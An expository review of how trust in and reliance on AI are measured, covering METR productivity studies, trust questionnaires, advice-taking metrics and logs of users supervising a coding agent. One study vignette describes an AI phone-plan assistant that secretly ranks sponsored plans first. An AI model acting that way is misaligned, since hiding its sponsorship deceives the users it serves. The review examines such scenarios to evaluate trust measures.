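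METR (2026) thinks that AI probably sped these developers up, but that the experiment is only very weak evidence of how much. Its main concern is that some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20, and wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

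A randomised experiment can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, an average of 27%. If she submits only the first 60, even a flawless experiment will find a saving of 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the tasks she submits, but it doesn't correct for the ones she leaves out.

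The people who expected the most from AI were the least likely to provide data on it. Trust therefore affects the measured outcome by influencing who provides data, apart from its effect on how people work. An office comparing reviewers with and without its AI could have the same problem if the reviewers who trusted the AI most refused to handle files without it.

METR concludes that its estimates are likely to be lower bounds. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers are at least roughly right about which tasks AI helps with most. They held back tasks where they expected large time savings, and the first group of developers had expected time savings that did not exist.

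The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away regardless of what they thought of AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin toss had assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. A few said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how much documentation they wrote, so tasks that took the same time would not have produced equivalent work.

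METR is considering several new designs. Researchers could assign fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit but would be less realistic than letting them do their own work. They could also have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then withhold fewer tasks, but someone who dislikes spending half her time without AI will be even less willing to risk spending all of it that way. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to take part, but would cost more.

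### Saving time and producing value

Even a perfect measurement of time can exaggerate what people gain from AI, because people change what they work on. METR (2026) gives an example in a note on task substitution. An engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes, and each document or code change takes her an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. She still splits her day equally, so she now produces four documents and eight code changes.

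With AI, her old day's work would take 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between these figures, because she benefits from writing more code changes but would not have spent the time to write the extra ones without AI. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

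The gap widens when AI saves more time. In a second example from METR, a code change took five hours before AI and takes one hour with it. The gains are then 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. The extreme case is jobs that people do only because AI has made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". For this reason, Amy Deng treated the time savings in her study of METR staff's coding-agent records as a soft upper bound on the true gain (METR, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, makes the same point about its own estimates of engineering time saved by AI.

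This ordering holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR notes that people act on the gain they perceive, and that if they perceive it wrongly, the order could reverse. Someone who trusts AI too much may shift time to tasks that it doesn't speed up.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers, and asked separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median estimate for speed was that AI made them 3 times as fast. For value, METR asked how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

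METR asked about value in three ways, which let it check the answers against each other. It gave respondents points for odd answers, such as reporting that AI had raised their speed but lowered their value, and removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for having too many points. Answers to the three questions correlated moderately. However, the question about the fraction of value gave a different result from the one about time, when the two should have nearly matched.

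Consistency between self-reports is a weak test of their accuracy. The developers in the 2025 experiment forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time and later estimated that it had saved 20%, but they had actually taken longer with it. METR compared a few of the survey's most extreme answers with outside evidence. Seven people had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

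METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 result, or they may have overreacted to it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Still, METR considers the averages plausible, and a survey can reach people who would never agree to give up AI for an experiment.

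### The speed of AI research at Anthropic

By late 2026 the question had moved from whether AI slows experienced developers down to how much it speeds up AI development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help was probably the main reason.

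The outcome here is how fast new models' scores rise on a combined index of benchmarks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the benchmarks' difficulty, and Lorica adds that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

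METR had no comparison group because no similar company was building such models without AI. It compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past instead, so it had to rule out other causes of the speed-up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is subjective.

Counting output still requires assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. That condition is worth testing because the 2025 developers wrote more code but finished later.

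Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls. Brinsa writes that, on average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The 12 and the 2 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that employees trust AI six times too much. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for the same training run, and one researcher told METR that people now try many ideas they would once have skipped, which raises speed by more than it raises value. METR would have needed to time the employees working without AI to find out whether they were right about their own speed.

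## What survey ratings show about trust

Task outcomes depend on the AI's accuracy and the user's skill as well as on trust, so researchers who want to measure trust itself usually ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. This makes sense because trust is an attitude, and people can report their attitudes. But their answers are evidence of calibrated trust only if the questions measure trust and evaluators can compare the answers with what the system can do.

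### Building a trust scale

A trust scale is a set of statements, called items, that people should agree or disagree with according to how much they trust a system. The scale used most widely in AI research was designed for automated systems in general. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published it in 2000. They grouped words that people connect with trust in machines, found two clusters, and drew 12 items from them. Seven items are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". People answer each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single score, researchers reverse the unfavourable answers, so that a 3 becomes a 5, and average all 12.

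What a trust score means depends on the survey's questions. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 questionnaire studies and found that 13 gave no clear definition of trust. Nearly all 45 studies included questions about competence or something close to it, and 24 also included questions about qualities such as benevolence and care. An average trust score of 5 can therefore be a rating of a system's competence in one study and of both its competence and its benevolence in another.

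Once researchers have a set of items, they check its internal consistency, which is how far the answers rise and fall together. This is one kind of measurement reliability. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If answers to every item vary by the same amount, it depends only on the number of items *k* and their average correlation *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found a very high alpha of 0.94 for the Jian scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.55 have the same alpha.

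But a high alpha doesn't show that the items all measure the same thing. Suppose the seven favourable items correlate with one another at 0.7, the five unfavourable ones do too, and items from different groups correlate at only 0.3. Alpha would still be 0.92. Researchers use factor analysis to look for such groups. A factor is an underlying quantity that would explain why answers to certain items move together. The analysis compares how well one, two or more factors reproduce the correlations in the data.

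### Better and worse systems

A useful scale should also give different scores to systems that deserve different amounts of trust. McGrath and colleagues tested this in two studies, each with 270 Americans recruited online. Participants read a short description of an AI system and filled in the Jian scale. The first study varied the system's performance. For example, some participants read that an AI assistant had once found them a phone plan they were happy with, while others read that the plan it found had poor reception and too little data. The second study varied integrity. The assistant either ranked plans by quality or put sponsored plans first without saying so.

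| What varied | System | Average score, worse version | Average score, better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Self-driving car | 2.95 | 4.55 |
| Performance | Phone-plan assistant | 3.38 | 5.03 |
| Performance | Medical diagnosis app | 2.66 | 4.66 |
| Integrity | Self-driving car | 3.03 | 4.78 |
| Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | 2.83 | 5.09 |
| Integrity | Flight-booking app | 3.18 | 4.83 |

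The differences are large, at 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, but the descriptions were very different too. A scale that distinguishes a good phone plan from six months of bad reception could still miss smaller changes. In Peters and Scharlau's study, which used other questions, participants hardly changed their ratings when their adviser's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%.

McGrath and colleagues also compared trust scores with participants' other answers. People who generally trust machines gave higher scores, most clearly when the system had behaved well. Generally trusting other people made little consistent difference, which is a reason not to assume that people who trust others also trust AI. Trust scores strongly predicted whether participants said they would follow the system. Together with the other variables, they explained 70% to 88% of the variation in these intentions. But the close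 match is unsurprising, because participants stated their intentions about an imaginary system just after rating their trust in it. McGrath and colleagues also accept that people don't always do what they intend.

The item "I am familiar with the system" correlated with the rest of the scale at only 0.33 to 0.39, while the best items reached about 0.9. People can be familiar with a system without trusting it, like an insurance clerk who despises the model she uses every day. The item can also distort repeated measurements. If a new user's answer to it rises from 1 to 7 over a few months, her overall score rises by half a point even if she trusts the system no more than before.

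### A three-item version

Twelve questions are too many to ask in the middle of a task, so McGrath and colleagues made a short form from the three items that performed best. These cover whether people are confident in the assistant, consider it reliable and can trust it. The researchers tested the short form in two more studies of the phone-plan assistant, with 182 and 180 participants. In each study, half the participants answered the full scale and half answered the short form.

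Both the full scale and the short form separated the good assistant from the bad one, but their scores differed. In the study that varied performance, the bad assistant averaged 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on the short form, while the good one averaged 5.05 and 5.22. An office that switched from the full scale to the short form could therefore see its trust score for a poor system fall by about 0.8 points even if users' trust had not changed.

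The short form has an alpha of 0.97. With only three items, this implies that the items correlate at about 0.92. People gave almost the same answer to all three, so a single question would probably have worked nearly as well for this purpose.

None of the three items on the short form is about integrity, yet scores fell from 5.30 to 2.92 when the assistant favoured its sponsors. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the short form responds to more than one aspect of trustworthiness. A simpler explanation is that the customer in the sponsored version also ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary, so the assistant had done its job badly as well as dishonestly. A better test would describe an assistant that hid its sponsorship but still found the best plan.

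### Trust and distrust as separate factors

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues tested this assumption for AI with 1,485 Americans. Each participant watched two videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. The AI behaved well in one video and failed in the other. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot made mistakes such as stating that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants answered the 12 items with "AI" in place of "system".

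A model with one factor fitted the answers poorly, and one with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well on every test. One common measure of misfit, which Scharowski and colleagues wanted below 0.06, fell from 0.157 to 0.103. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70. This figure overstates how closely they are opposed, because it combines ratings of AI that worked and AI that failed, and the failures both lowered trust and raised distrust. The averages and spreads in the paper imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

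Someone can score high on both trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a person who has seen a chatbot write good poems and invent scientific references. She has grounds to trust it with poetry and distrust it with references, and both attitudes are calibrated. A person who has never used a chatbot may score low on both because he has no grounds for either.

The usual single score hides this difference. If the first person answers 6 to every item, her score is 4.3 once the distrust items are reversed. If the second answers 2 to every item, his is 3.7. Both scores suggest moderate trust, although one person knows the system's strengths and weaknesses and the other knows nothing about it. Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately. McGrath and colleagues found the same two factors but still consider the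 total score usable, mainly because its alpha is high. That is a weak reason, since two distinct groups of items can easily produce a high alpha. Their short form contains only favourable items, so a low score could mean either distrust or lack of experience.

Someone can also score high on both trust and distrust for other reasons. The housing reviewer might trust the AI on routine applications and distrust it on unusual ones. If an evaluator asked her about each kind separately, she might report high trust and low distrust for routine applications and the reverse for unusual ones. Her mixed score would then come mostly from a question that didn't separate the two. She might also think the AI is accurate but fear what its few mistakes will do to families. The videos offer some support for this, since the car that drove perfectly got a higher distrust score (2.90) than the chatbot that answered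 perfectly (2.31), and participants considered the car much riskier.

The second factor may instead come from the wording of the items. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others misread negative statements, so favourable and unfavourable items can form separate groups even when they measure the same attitude. Both research teams acknowledge this. Scharowski and colleagues reply that there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that the two relate differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated with trust at 0.41 but with distrust at only −0.17, while negative feelings correlated with distrust at 0.46 and with trust at −0.32. This is some evidence for two attitudes, but the questions about feelings also used positive and negative words, so the same answering habits could have contributed. A stronger test would use favourable and unfavourable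 wording for each attitude. Until then, reporting two scores loses no information, because readers can still calculate the total.

### Asking in the system's own units

Even a perfect trust scale cannot show by itself whether trust is calibrated. When the housing reviewer rates her trust at 5 out of 7, she may expect the AI to be right 95% of the time but worry about its mistakes, or expect it to be right 60% of the time and think that impressive for a computer.

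Converting a survey rating to a percentage doesn't reveal what a respondent meant by it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a study of explainable AI, rescaled a 1-to-5 questionnaire to run from 0 to 1 and compared the result with the AI's accuracy. The participants' average answer was 3.89, which becomes about 0.72 if the lowest answer counts as 0, but 0.78 if the average is divided by 5. For an AI with 75% accuracy, the first conversion would show too little trust and the second too much.

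Asking people to estimate the AI's accuracy is a better way to measure calibration than asking how much they trust it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) used six trust items with seven-point answers, such as "I can depend on the AI", and separately asked people roughly how accurate they thought the AI was. An evaluator can subtract the AI's true accuracy from the accuracy estimates, but not from the trust ratings.

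An evaluator could also ask the housing reviewer, "How many of the AI's next ten answers will be right?" The evaluator should compare the reply with the AI's long-run record rather than the next ten results, because an AI with 80% accuracy gets exactly eight out of ten right only about 30% of the time. Asking separately about ten routine applications and ten unusual ones would show whether the reviewer knows where the AI is weak.

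Researchers can pay people for accurate estimates. Ventura and colleagues, for example, gave a bonus to the best tenth of their participants. Researchers can't reward accuracy in trust ratings, because nobody knows the right answer. Estimates can still be badly wrong, whatever units they use, as METR found when it checked some of the largest gains that technical workers reported in its survey. Expected accuracy is also only part of trust. A reviewer who correctly expects 80% accuracy may still be unwilling to depend on the AI when a family could lose its home.

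### One question asked three times

People may not make such fine distinctions when they answer. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK evaluate an AI that looked for melanoma in pictures of skin. Each participant saw 15 cases, each with the picture, the AI's melanoma score, a second score for how familiar such a picture was to the AI, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Participants then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100.

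Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy were nearly identical. Trust correlated with trustworthiness at 0.93 and with estimated accuracy at 0.87, and trustworthiness correlated with estimated accuracy at 0.91. These correlations are about as high as those between the three items in McGrath and colleagues' short form, which are supposed to measure one thing. The averages were also close, at 70 for both trust and trustworthiness and 72 for estimated accuracy.

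Participants changed their trust ratings from case to case, so they weren't just leaving the sliders in the same place throughout. The internal consistency of the ratings across the 15 cases was 0.82, which implies that a person's ratings of any two cases correlated at only about 0.2. Within each case, however, answers to the three questions hardly differed, so participants seem to have formed one impression of each prediction and reported it three times.

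Trust and expected accuracy may still be different attitudes. The participants answered all three questions about the same prediction, on similar sliders, and had nothing to lose if the AI was wrong about a stranger's skin. Someone deciding whether to have a mole removed might rate a prediction as 90% likely to be right and still not trust it. Researchers could test this by raising the stakes while keeping the AI's accuracy the same. If trust fell and estimated accuracy didn't, people would be distinguishing the two. In a low-stakes study like this one, though, trust ratings add little information to accuracy ratings, which researchers can also check against the AI's actual accuracy.

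Ventura and colleagues also tested whether people adjust to the quality of the AI's predictions. They divided the cases into five packages in which the AI did better or worse. The package explained 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust but about 31% of the variation in calibration, meaning the gap between trust and various measures of the AI's performance. They infer that participants noticed the differences in quality, but the 31% is poor evidence for this. If everyone answered 70, and the AI were right on 60% of one package and 80% of another, the errors would be +10 and −10, and the package would explain all of the variation in them even though nobody had noticed a difference. The 6.4% is more informative, and it is modest.

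Participants had little chance to do better because the researchers did not tell them the correct diagnoses. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) proposes that people judge a system from cues, and that the accuracy of their judgement depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether people notice and use them. Participants lacked the most relevant cue, whether the AI had been right, which probably helps explain why their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

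### When to ask

Researchers most often use long scales like Jian's once, at the end of a task. A single rating can't show how trust reached that level. A researcher who had surveyed Peters and Scharlau's participants only at the end would have found low trust in a 90% accurate adviser, and might have concluded that trust had been low from the start.

A rating given at the end of a task can also miss what people thought about particular cases. Before the task, Ventura and colleagues warned one group that small changes to a picture, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the AI's prediction. This group's case-by-case ratings differed from those of a group that had seen no examples, but their final questionnaire scores did not differ after the researchers adjusted for participants' general tendency to trust AI and other characteristics. The package of cases explained 6.4% of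 the variation in the case-by-case ratings but only 0.2% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. A general questionnaire may mostly measure a person's overall opinion of AI, which changes little after seeing 15 pictures.

Asking people to rate their trust repeatedly interrupts their work and may also change how they do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. A reviewer who has to rate her trust before every batch of applications may start to wonder whether she trusts the AI too much, and check more files than she otherwise would. The evaluator would then be measuring behaviour that the questionnaire had partly caused.

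Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether answering a trust questionnaire changes how people use an AI. In their study at the University of Lübeck, an AI gave recommendations to 149 participants as they judged patterns in pictures. Some participants answered the questionnaire before the first block of pictures and the rest before the second, and the questionnaire was either short or long. Neither its timing nor its length affected how often participants agreed with the AI or how long they took. Their rate of agreement did match the accuracy the researchers had told them to expect.

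The experiment was big enough to detect a fairly large effect but not a small one. Only the first block compares people who had answered the questionnaire with people who hadn't, and there were about 75 in each group. A simple comparison of groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations, which would be about 7 percentage points if people's rates of agreement had a standard deviation of 15 points. There would have been less than a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 3 points. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 400 people in each group.

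The result is reassuring about a single questionnaire before a block of work, but less so about three sliders after every case, which might make people far more conscious of their trust. Evaluators who want frequent ratings can test whether the questions change behaviour by leaving them out for a randomly chosen group and comparing how often the two groups follow the AI.

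## What recorded behaviour shows about trust

People can misjudge their own trust in an AI, and asking about it may change how they work. Researchers therefore also record what people do with the AI's output, such as following it, editing it or stopping it midway. These records don't depend on people's memory or how they interpret survey questions. But they rarely show why someone acted, and people rely on AI for many reasons besides trust.

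### Answers before and after advice

In the simplest experiments, participants see each case with the AI's advice and answer once. Researchers can then calculate an agreement rate, the share of answers that match the advice. The housing reviewer followed 90 of 100 recommendations, so her agreement rate is 90%.

This can't show how far the AI influenced her, because she may already have reached 62 of those 90 answers before seeing the advice.

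To find out what the advice changed, many researchers use a two-step procedure called a judge-advisor system, in which participants answer alone, see the advice and then give a final answer. The reviewer's 100 applications might divide like this:

| | Cases | Final answer matches the AI's | Final answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, reviewer agreed at first | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| AI right, reviewer disagreed at first | 24 | 21 | 3 |
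| AI wrong, reviewer agreed at first | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| AI wrong, reviewer disagreed at first | 14 | 7 | 7 |

Researchers calculate six common measures from such a table:

- agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all answers = 90/100 = 90%
- switch rate = answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from it = 28/38 = 74%
- over-reliance = final answers that match wrong advice / all wrong advice = 13/20 = 65%
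- under-reliance = final answers that reject right advice / all right advice = 3/80 = 4%
- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed on right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice = 21/24 = 88%
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice = 7/14 = 50%

If a colleague's first answers matched the advice on 90 of 100 applications and she never changed an answer, her agreement rate would also be 90%, but her switch rate would be 0%.

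RAIR and RSR are useful only as a pair. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. The reviewer switched in 88% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 50% of those where it was wrong, so she was at least partly selective. (This is the comparison of hits and false alarms from signal detection theory, limited to cases where she and the AI first disagreed.) But she could have got similar scores without judging the AI's advice at all, if she switched whenever she felt unsure of her own answer and felt unsure more often when she was wrong.

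The two measures also leave out the 62 cases where she agreed with the AI from the start. Her RSR is calculated from only 14 cases, so a different decision on one of them would change it by 7 percentage points.

### Moving part of the way

When the answer is a number, people can take some of the advice without taking all of it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

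*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a person who estimates a flight distance at 400 km, receives advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. She has moved halfway towards the advice, so the weight she gives it is 0.5. If her final estimate goes past 500 km, the weight is above 1, and researchers usually count it as 1.

The formula ignores direction, so she would also score 0.5 if she moved away from the advice to 350 km. It is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice. People with very different habits can also have the same average: 0.5 could describe someone who always moves halfway to the advice or someone who adopts it fully half the time and ignores it otherwise.

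*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of data from 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. People's beliefs about an adviser therefore affected how much they used the advice, as one would expect if reliance partly reflects trust. But these percentages can't show whether the trust was calibrated, because that depends on how accurate the adviser was. Moving 37% of the way is too little if the adviser is as accurate as the person and their errors are independent, since the best policy is then to move halfway, but it may be too much if the adviser is much worse.

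How much weight people give advice depends on the task as well as the adviser. In an experiment in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people gave an algorithm's advice about 11 percentage points more weight than a crowd's on easy problems, and the gap grew as the problems got harder. They may have trusted algorithms more on hard problems or trusted themselves less, either of which would raise the weight of advice.

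### Three views of appropriate reliance

Experimenters haven't agreed on which measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis, covers 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Ten used RAIR, 9 used RSR, 8 reported agreement rates and 8 reported switch rates. Twenty used a two-step procedure, at least in part. These counts probably make the field look more careful than it is, because the review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

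Raees and Papangelis sort the experiments by their view of appropriate reliance. Ten take what they call the traditional view, which compares the person's final answer with the AI's and ignores the person's initial answer. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 along with RAIR and RSR. This view counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, because those are the only cases where a change of answer can show whether the person chose well between the two. The remaining two take the dominance view, which concerns whether the AI's influence helps or harms people's decisions.

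The views differ most on the six applications where the reviewer and the AI independently made the same mistake. The traditional view counts all six as over-reliance, while the appropriateness view leaves them out because the advice didn't change her mind. Leaving them out makes sense for a researcher studying influence, although the AI's agreement may have stopped her from looking again. An office that wants to know how many of the AI's mistakes get past its staff should count them.

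Inconsistent terms add to the difficulty. Correcting a wrong first answer on the AI's advice is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. Reported over-reliance may therefore refer to opposite outcomes in different papers.

Papers that define a rate the same way can still use different denominators. The reviewer gave up 7 right answers for wrong advice, which is 50% of the 14 cases where she could have done so. The appendix to the review divides the same 7 cases by all 38 initial disagreements, which gives 18%. (The appendix also mistakenly inverts the formula for weight of advice, so the flight estimate would score 2 instead of 0.5.) An evaluator who compares rates from different papers needs to check each denominator.

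The experiments have other limits. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people, mostly through crowd-working sites, and participants' lack of expertise or stake in the task was acknowledged in about half of the studies. Seven used a simulated AI. Most measured reliance in one-off interactions, which can't show how reliance develops as people learn what a system gets wrong.

### When a first answer changes the final one

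Two-step procedures show how advice influences people's answers, but committing to an answer first may change how people decide. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same* with 298 people recruited online. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They looked at the grades, exams, family background and fee payments of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for 4 of the 15. About half the participants saw the advice straight away, while the others had to predict alone first. Some people in each group also saw which facts the AI had supposedly used.

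Participants agreed with the AI 73% of the time. The two-step group answered before seeing the AI's advice, and changed their answer in only 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. If that group also agreed with the AI about 73% of the time, its first answers already matched the AI's about 59% of the time, which is roughly four-fifths of the agreement. The group's first answers were 67% accurate and the AI's were 73% accurate, so on yes-or-no questions they would match about 58% of the time by chance if their mistakes were independent.

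Spillner and colleagues also had participants fill in a trust questionnaire at the end. People who gave higher ratings followed the AI only slightly more. Ratings correlated at 0.25 with both agreement and switching, while agreement and switching correlated with each other at 0.70. Those who thought they knew more about universities gave higher ratings without relying on the AI more, perhaps because its predictions confirmed what they already believed.

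The two-step procedure increased over-reliance, raising the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation by about 58%. A person who would otherwise accept 40% of the AI's mistakes would accept about 51%. This was surprising because an earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues had found that asking people for their own answer first reduced over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into their own prediction were more open to the AI's. It is hard to know how far the result would apply to other tasks, because all participants saw the same four mistakes, and something about those four students may have made the AI's advice persuasive to anyone who had looked closely at their files. Participants also earned £3 however well they predicted, so they had nothing at stake.

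Asking for a first answer evidently can affect reliance, and the direction may depend on the task. An office that will show reviewers the AI's advice immediately shouldn't estimate their over-reliance from a two-step trial. It could instead ask for first answers on a small random sample of applications and compare the final decisions on those with the rest. Or it could have some reviewers work without the AI, which would show how often people's own answers match the AI's on average, but not which decisions the AI had changed.

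### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

In everyday use, evaluators seldom know the right answers and rarely have a record of what people would have done without the AI, but they do have logs, sometimes from very large numbers of people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes code and runs commands. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed its settings.

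Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) If automatic approval were a sign of trust and interruption a sign of distrust, experienced users would have shown both more trust and more distrust.

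Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a rough calculation suggests it is incomplete. Suppose the interruption rate within each mode stayed the same, and turns were split between the modes in the same proportions as sessions. The move to automatic approval would then raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns only if people interrupted 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others. A difference that large is possible, but experienced users probably also interrupted more often within at least one mode.

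Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more human input. Interruptions could then rise even if users trusted the agent as much as before and supervised it no better.

The default setting could explain part of the rise in automatic approval. Users had to approve actions manually until they found out how to change the setting. Some may have been willing to let the agent run without manual approval from their first day, but taken fifty sessions to make the change.

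The experienced users may also have behaved differently from the start. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Suppose 100 casual users automatically approve everything in 15% of their sessions and stop using the product within a few weeks, while 25 enthusiasts do so in 40% of theirs and keep using it. The average would rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. To rule this out, an analyst would have to follow the same people from their early sessions to their late ones.

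People may also have come to trust the agent more, which is how Anthropic explains why automatic approval rose gradually. These explanations could all be true at once, and the two published curves can't separate them.

The reasons for interruptions make them even harder to interpret as distrust. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Claude itself classified the reasons because privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the sessions.

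A log of interruptions also leaves out any supervision that didn't lead to one. A programmer who reads every line as the agent writes it and finds nothing to object to produces the same log as one who is away from the desk. METR's screen recordings could distinguish the two, but few evaluators have similar recordings.

Stopping 9% of turns could be excellent supervision or a waste of time, depending on whether the agent had gone wrong in those turns. Anthropic came closest to measuring this in its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Well-calibrated staff would intervene less as the agent became more successful. But these are averages, which don't show whether staff intervened in the turns that had gone wrong, and again Claude judged which tasks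 had succeeded.

### Typing, deleting and checking

Logs from a code editor record smaller actions. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 developers who used editors made by JetBrains. Half used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and half never used it in the two years from October 2022. The researchers also surveyed 62 professional developers who used AI and interviewed five of them.

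| | AI users, change per month | Non-users, change per month | What surveyed AI users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% said productivity had risen |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 | 44% said they edited their code more, 50% saw no change |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% said they reused more outside code, 44% saw no change |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% said they switched context more, 53% saw no change |

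AI users' deletions rose about 13 times as fast as non-users'. The logs don't record whose code they deleted or why, so the rise doesn't show that they had become more critical of the AI's code. A developer might remove a bad suggestion, tidy up her own work, or try three good suggestions and keep the best. AI users' typing also rose nearly eight times as fast as non-users', which could account for much of the extra deleting, because developers who write more have more to delete.

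The survey answers are inconclusive, because half the respondents had noticed no change in their editing. Sergeyuk and colleagues attribute the gap between the survey and the logs to people's limited memory of their own habits. It could also arise because the two groups were recruited separately, and because only 67 of the 1,231 developers invited to the survey completed it. The question also asked how often people edited their code, and a developer who writes and deletes twice as much may reasonably say that her editing habits are the same.

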